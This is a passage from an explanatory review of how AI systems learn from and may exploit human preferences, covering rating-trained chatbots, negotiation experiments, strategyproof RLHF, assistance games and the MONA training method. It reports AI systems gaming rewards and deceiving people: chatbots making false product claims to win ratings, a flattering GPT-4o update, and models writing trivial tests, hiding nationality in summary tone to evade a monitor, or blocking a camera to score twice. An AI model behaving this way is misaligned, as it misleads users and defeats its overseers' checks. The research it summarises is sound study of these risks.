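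| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the person paid. An average of −0.16 therefore means that users of the first chatbot would have done better, on the whole, to buy nothing.

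The two chatbots were almost equally popular before the outcome, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The first chatbot's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. In simulations, its satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while utility fell. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and university courses.

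The harm also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a set of general tests for false statements, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained with simulated outcomes scored 0.50.

This is good evidence, from real people, that a system can gain approval by raising expectations it does not meet. But the experiment didn't test whether a system can infer people's preferences, because the experimenters assigned the requirements and the participants asked about them openly. The chatbot's training also rewarded high ratings rather than sales, and false claims were an easy way to get high ratings in this setting.

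The simulated outcome removes that incentive because it does not depend on what the chatbot claimed. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot can't improve its rating by giving the customer a false impression of the product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences take a long time to appear or depend on many later decisions.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

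In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had been trained partly on users' immediate reactions, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained that training on these ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well on the usual automated tests. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said that it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

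The ratings came from many people, and OpenAI described a general change in the model's behavior. It did not report that the model had learned what each person would accept and used that against them. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for the concern about immediate approval than for the comparison with Alice's search.

In the second case, developers learned from people's pairwise choices. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers tested many private variants of their models on the site and published only the best one's score. Meta alone tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

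Testing many variants raises the published score even if none is better than the others. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that chance typically moves a measured rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants do differ, the developer also learns what voters like.

The votes were also useful as training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In one of their experiments, adding data from the site to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a related test. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

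Like Alice, these developers tried different options on people, watched which ones people chose, and then committed to the most successful one. The developers gained a higher place in the ranking, and the voters lost nothing by choosing the answer they preferred. Any harm fell on people who relied on the ranking to find the best model, and on developers who had fewer chances to test.

### Negotiators that know what the other side wants

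Negotiation experiments test more directly whether a system can profit from knowing someone's preferences. Alice could do so immediately if she knew Bob's midpoint, but language models often fail to do anything comparable.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Qwen3 negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side gave them different weights. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A negotiator's utility was 0 at the point where it should walk away and 1 at its ideal deal.

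| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069. That is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller lost 0.044, which is less than twice the standard error and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

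Early in the negotiation, the sellers often identified in their written reasoning what the buyer wanted, but they then tended to offer it without asking for anything valuable in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way. The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much each side cared about price.

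Cosentino and colleagues then required each negotiator to state what it would give and what it wanted in exchange before making an offer. The resulting agreements were no more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

A seller who does not know the buyer's limit has to search for it, and ordinary language models seem to do little of this, too. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), models sold optional car extras to simulated buyers over at most five rounds. The seller knew its own costs and a few facts about the buyer, such as age and income group, but not how much the buyer would pay. Lei compared three language models with a random seller and with a simple rule that started at about 2.2 times the list price of the extras and gradually dropped to 1.1 times.

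| Seller | Average profit | Deals closed | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $14,774 | 73% | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $6,749 | 99% | 1.03 |
| Random | $6,572 | 58% | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | $5,980 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4,514 | 100% | 1.00 |

The language models asked for too little, so almost everyone bought in the first round. The negotiation ended once a buyer accepted, so a seller could find the most a buyer would pay only by risking refusals. Alice doesn't have this problem, because she gets another cake the next day whichever piece Bob takes.

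A longer set of instructions made DeepSeek V4 Flash even more cautious and reduced its average profit to $4,143. The three models in the table ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Lei also tried a larger DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on, but in 100 negotiations it too settled in the first round and earned $5,232 on average.

### Systems that do learn to extract

Despite these failures, language models may still be able to search for a person's limit and exploit it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 bought and sold items in 15,000 negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit. When a profitable deal was possible, the surplus was the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept.

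OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 77% of the surplus as a seller and closed about 96% of the possible deals. It opened at three times its own minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price over several rounds until the buyer accepted. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, because the seller used a series of offers to find out how much each buyer would pay. o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, but only 68% against another copy of itself.

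The seller had an advantage in this game because it named the first price. That can't fully explain o3's success, since two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly under the same rules. Bergemann and colleagues also gave every model detailed tactical advice, such as opening with an aggressive offer and conceding in small steps, which may have helped o3. Lei's instructions included much less such advice.

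Bargaining pressure also led some models to break their own limits. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time. This harms the seller more than Alice harms Bob, who always gets at least half the cake by his own measure.

Training smaller models to bargain gave mixed results. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 led the models to close more deals, but they lost part of the increase in their share. The training reward did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting.

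Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, had more success with a reward based on profit. Their seller, a Qwen3 model, negotiated separately with three buyers who had low, medium and high budgets. It did not know which buyer had which budget, and all three opened with similarly low bids. It could send only a few messages in total, so it had to choose which buyers to pursue. The seller scored up to 1 for a profitable sale, 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking a rule, such as offering to sell below cost.

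The seller's behaviour changed in three stages over 72 rounds of training.

1. In the first 12 rounds, it learned not to sell at a loss. The share of negotiations with this error fell from about 25% to 0.5%.
2. Until about round 30, it learned to close more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It concentrated on whichever buyer seemed ready to accept.
3. After that, it began to contact more buyers before settling on one. The share of its sales that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%. In completed deals, it captured 68% of the gap between its cost and the list price by the end of training, up from about 7% shortly before this stage began.

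The seller learned both search and extraction from a reward that measured only profit. The search may have been fairly simple, though, because the richest buyer could always afford the public list price and the other two never could. A seller that holds to that price can identify the richest buyer without estimating anyone's exact limit. In one published example, the seller began by telling two of the buyers in turn that it could not go below the list price of $34.99. Liu and colleagues report that the seller also did well with unfamiliar budgets and bargaining styles.

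They attribute the poor bargaining of ordinary models partly to RLHF, which rewards politeness and cooperation. If they are right, training on human approval makes a model less likely to exploit people when bargaining over money, though it also encourages the flattery and false promises that Liang and colleagues and Williams and colleagues observed. A company that wanted a better bargainer could train a model on profit instead, as Liu and colleagues did.

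### Search and extraction against real people

None of these studies shows a system that learns from one person's choices what they will accept and then uses that to leave them with less. Liu and colleagues' seller did both, but its buyers were language models. Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game comes closest with real people, because the adversary adapted to each investor and took real money from them. But it relied on a model of how other people had invested, and it profited by winning the investor's trust and then betraying it.

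Ali and colleagues' experiment on cancer diagnosis showed that the search alone works on people, but they used the answers only to predict further choices. In a direct test, a program could repeatedly divide a set of small prizes, let a participant choose a share, and keep the rest, adjusting each division to his earlier choices. Researchers could then compare his total with what he would have received if the program had always offered the same division.

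Such a test would also show whether people stay myopic when their choices start to leave them worse off. Cen and colleagues note that many users of online platforms already choose strategically. A participant who noticed that his options were getting worse might start refusing the better option, as Bob does when he plans ahead.

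## What changes when the overseer plans ahead, teaches or changes his mind?

A person who thinks about how a system will use his answers may hide or exaggerate his preferences. If he trusts the system, he may take extra care to make them clear. Either way, his answers don't mean what the same answers would mean from a myopic chooser.

### Do people answer with the future in mind?

Many people do plan ahead, at least when they think they will benefit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would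 give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave the rest no information. The player actually picked every song in these sessions at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

Listeners who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds and spend less time on each one. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to teach the player more, which a myopic listener would not do.

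Cen and colleagues doubt that participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because people told that listening time mattered used the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing, although their instructions did not mention the buttons. But the planning was not very thorough. Telling people that listening time mattered did not significantly change how long they listened on average, and people who expected recommendations did not respond more strongly to information about the algorithm.

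In a survey afterwards, nearly half of respondents said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't see too much of the same, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

People may also change their choices just because they believe a machine can predict them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people could take either Box B alone or Box B and a guaranteed reward. When the researchers told them that an AI's prediction of their choice determined what was in Box B, 42% to 45% gave up the guaranteed reward. Significantly fewer did so when a random wheel determined the contents.

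Neither experiment involved people rating an AI's answers. A paid rater who will never use the finished model has little to gain by planning ahead, but someone who rates a chatbot he uses every day is in much the same position as the music listeners.

*Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* put 133 people in Alice's position instead of Bob's in a laboratory experiment. They repeatedly cut a cake worth 120 points to them, and a computer program always took the piece it valued more. Cutting at their own midpoint would have earned them 60 points. They averaged 68 in the first round and 82 in the fifth, though the experimenters had not yet told them anything about the program's preferences.

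They searched badly. Only 24% avoided every cut that the program's earlier choices had shown to be a mistake. A typical error was to cut further left after the program had taken the right-hand piece. That cut was certain to leave them with less. So even a clumsy search succeeds against a myopic chooser. The study does not show whether people would be myopic if they were the ones choosing.

### Raters who try to steer the model

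When several people rate the same system, each may want to pull it towards his own tastes. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if raters choose their answers to do this. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model he likes better by misrepresenting his preferences, whatever the other raters do.

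One of their examples has two raters and two styles of answer. Suppose the first rater cares only about directness and the second only about friendliness. Style A scores 0.50 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on friendliness. The developer estimates each rater's values from that rater's comparisons and picks the style with the higher total estimated value to the two raters.

| | Style A | Style B |
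|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater pretends to get | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after his lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first rater lies by answering as if he disliked friendliness as much as he likes directness. The developer then picks style B, which gives the first rater 0.75 instead of 0.50.

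A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine raters care slightly about accuracy, with a weight of 1/9 each, and a tenth cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.990 on accuracy and nothing on humour. Answer B scores nothing on accuracy, 0.100 on humour and 0.995 on exclamation marks. Nobody cares about exclamation marks, but the tenth rater pretends to care only about them, with a weight of 1. The developer therefore estimates the total value of answer B at 0.995 and that of answer A at 0.990, and chooses B. The real total value falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the liar gets all of it. By varying these numbers, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one rater can make the result almost as bad as possible.

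He can exaggerate like this even though he only says which of two answers is better. In the Bradley-Terry model, a stronger preference shows up as more consistent choices. If two answers differ by 1 on a feature, someone who gives that feature a weight of 1/9 picks the higher-scoring answer 53% of the time, and someone who gives it a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time. So the liar can exaggerate just by choosing more consistently than the other raters. This example is extreme, though, because the honest raters barely care about the result.

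A fully strategyproof method, under which nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, would stop him, but with k raters it can produce a result k times worse than the best one. The proof relies on Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that such a voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose there are ten raters and the rule always follows the first. His favourite model is worth 1 to him and almost nothing to the others, while another model is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The rule picks his favourite, for a total of about 1 instead of nearly 10. A rule limited to two models does just as badly when everyone wants a third.

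Like Bob, a rater chooses between only two options in each comparison. He would have no reason to lie if his answer decided only that comparison. He does have a reason, because all the answers together determine which of a great many models is selected, just as Bob's choices today affect the cuts he sees tomorrow.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the pessimistic median.

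1. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately from his comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out the range of weights that the rater's answers do not rule out.
3. For each feature, the developer takes the median weight across the raters. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. The developer scores every possible model by the lowest value it could have within that range, and picks the model with the highest score.

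Using the median of the raters' weights makes exaggeration useless. Suppose five raters give friendliness weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.24 and the median is 0.3. If the first rater claims a weight of −5, the average drops to −0.72 but the median doesn't move. He could move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.3, which would raise it when he wants it lower.

This protection depends on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This assumption rules out trade-offs like the one between directness and friendliness in the first example. Raters may still gain a little by lying, because a small error in the estimates can change whether the median is positive or negative.

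The method also needs a great deal of data. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, its shortfall from the best model is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. With 100 raters, each would need to make about a million comparisons before the second term was as small as the first. Real performance could be better, since this is only an upper limit.

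The first term shrinks as more raters join only if the median weight approaches the average. The proof assumes that extreme weights are rare, but this does not guarantee that the median will approach the average. Suppose 60% of raters like friendliness slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% dislike it strongly, with a weight of −1. The average is −0.34, but the median stays at 0.1 however many raters there are. The method would make the model as friendly as possible, against the raters' combined interests.

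### A person who wants the system to learn

A person may also choose something other than his favourite to help the system understand him. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff. Only the person knows what the payoff depends on, so the robot has to infer it from his actions.

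In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth 1 to the person, but the robot doesn't know how that value is split between them and starts by treating every split as equally likely. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51.

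| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A myopic person would make two staples, and the robot would overestimate how much he prefers them. A person who plans ahead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 but gaining 4.10 from the robot's better choice. In the best pair of strategies, he makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.446 and 0.554. A myopic person would do so only if a paperclip was worth exactly 0.50.

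Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot how to move around a map where places differed in value. A demonstrator who only wanted the best result went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who wanted to teach visited several valuable places. Over 500 random sets of values, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person again taught, and the robot earned more for him by treating his actions as lessons.

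The robot can go wrong if it assumes a person is teaching when they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the grass is allowed and sees the person use the pavement. Its belief should fall to one third if it expects no teaching, but if it expects teaching, it will be certain, perhaps wrongly, that the grass is forbidden.

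They prove that, in any game where both players get the same payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does at least as well as one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. The proof assumes that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. It also assumes that, when the robot takes actions at face value, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't.

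Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who moved around a grid with safe and costly tiles. Some played only for their own points. The others knew a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was no more accurate than the literal-minded one. Only 70% of these would-be teachers fitted the standard model of a teacher better than the model of someone just playing. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

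### Whether to hide or reveal

A chooser often can't tell whether a learner's interests match his or oppose them. Hiding his preferences protects him from a learner with opposed interests, but it also makes it harder for a learner that shares his interests to help him.

Suppose a shopper doesn't know whether an online assistant works for him or for the seller. If he tells it everything, an assistant on his side will find him a laptop worth $100 more to him, while an assistant on the seller's side will charge him $300 more. He can expect to gain by telling it everything only if he is more than 75% sure that it is on his side.

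He can often do better by revealing only some of his preferences. The assistant needs to know what he will use the laptop for, but not the most he would pay. Revealing priorities can be safe even when the other side has opposed interests. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, buyers did better when the seller knew what they wanted most, although those sellers were poor bargainers. Partial disclosure doesn't protect Bob in the one-cut game, because Alice needs to know only his midpoint.

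A chooser could also watch whether his options improve. Bob's best piece gets worse as Alice learns, whereas a helpful system's answers should get better. But this check can mislead him early on, because a learner that plans ahead can be generous at first, as the profit-seeking adversary was in Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game.

The learner has a similar problem, because it can't tell from a single choice why someone picked the option he likes less. Bob takes the left piece at 0.625 to mislead Alice, the person in the office-supplies example makes one of each to inform the robot, and a rater might have pressed the wrong button. If users protect themselves by hiding their preferences from every system, an honest developer gets worse data. That developer would therefore benefit from credibly committing not to use people's answers against them, much as Alice made honest choices worthwhile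 for a patient Bob by announcing her plan in advance.

### A short-sighted system with a far-sighted overseer

Developers could train the system to be myopic, so that the person doesn't have to outwit one that plans ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow later. A system can therefore learn to do something now because it makes a high score easier to get later, even if nobody would approve of the plan. In MONA, training looks at one step at a time and rewards each action by

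immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The system can still carry out long plans, but only because a person expects each step to help. This is equivalent to giving the system a discount factor of 0.

If Alice had a discount factor of 0 and was cautious, she would cut at 1/2 every day, because she would not accept a loss today to learn something useful for tomorrow. If she were willing to gamble, she could still exploit Bob a little. Suppose she has seen him take the right piece at 1/2 and thinks his midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Cutting at 0.625 would then give her 0.5625 on average, so it is worth doing for today's cake alone, and she also learns more about his midpoint from his choice.

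Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the code was better.
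- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
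- In a simple grid world, a program had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary planning, it blocked the camera with one box and scored twice by pushing both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

These were small, artificial tests. The researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The loan result is also weak evidence about the effect of monitoring, because the model still hid nationality in the tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it.

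The approval has to come from a prediction rather than the result. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the hidden signals came back when the researchers used its score as the approval for the summary. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to show raters a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback based on outcomes may reduce flattery but encourages multi-step schemes.

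MONA does not prevent a bad action that earns a high reward in a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. A system trained with MONA still gains by convincing the overseer that a harmful action will turn out well. It may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that no overseer can recognise in advance. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players at the time. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

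The method also restricts only the system's own planning, so a company can still use a myopic user's answers against him when it trains the next version.

### When preferences change

Bob's tastes may change after Alice has settled on a cut. For example, his midpoint might start moving from 2/3 towards 1/2 by 0.001 a round. The more precisely she searched for his midpoint, the sooner her result becomes outdated.

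| Search cuts | Alice settles at | Distance from Bob's midpoint | Bob switches sides after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.042 | 42 rounds |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.010 | 11 rounds |
| 7 | 0.664 | 0.003 | 3 rounds |

When he switches, her payoff falls to between 0.34 and 0.38. She can follow him by moving her cut to the left each time this happens. If she moves it only slightly, he soon switches again, but if she moves it a long way, she gives up more of the surplus. With the best step, about 0.025, she gets about 0.025 less per round than she would if she always knew his midpoint, for as long as the midpoint keeps moving.

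If his midpoint moves to the right instead, she doesn't notice. He keeps taking the right-hand piece and she keeps getting 0.656, even if she could now get 0.80. She could find out only by cutting further to the right from time to time, which risks leaving her with a worse piece. A Bob who plans ahead could also pretend that his tastes had changed.

A reward model that assumes fixed preferences adapts more slowly when they change. Suppose a person prefers the shorter of two answers in 80 of his first 100 comparisons, then changes his mind and prefers it in only 20 of the next 100. The pooled data show a 50% preference, so the model treats him as indifferent to length, though he never was. The developer could give older comparisons less weight, but that would leave less data for averaging out the person's mistakes.

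A system may also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose Alice persuaded Bob to value the right end of the cake so much that his midpoint moved from 2/3 to 0.80. She could then keep 0.80 of the cake, and the rest would still be worth half to him. He would not complain, and his regret would still be zero, even though his piece is worth only 0.30 by his old tastes.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that cases like this make preferences the wrong target for AI systems with a broad role. If a person's preferences change or depend on the situation, it is unclear which the system should satisfy. They accept that a system can learn a score from people's judgements for a narrow task, where people are willing to weigh the relevant goods against one another. But they want a general assistant to follow standards for what a good assistant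 should do, agreed on by everyone affected. Under a standard of fair division, Alice could not justify taking 0.80 of the cake by pointing out that Bob was now content with the rest.

But people would still have to choose the standards, and some would want standards that favoured them. Tan and colleagues prefer negotiated agreement to adding up preferences, partly because adding them up gives people a reason to misreport them, but negotiators can also misrepresent what they want. If the parties voted on three or more proposals, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem would apply again.
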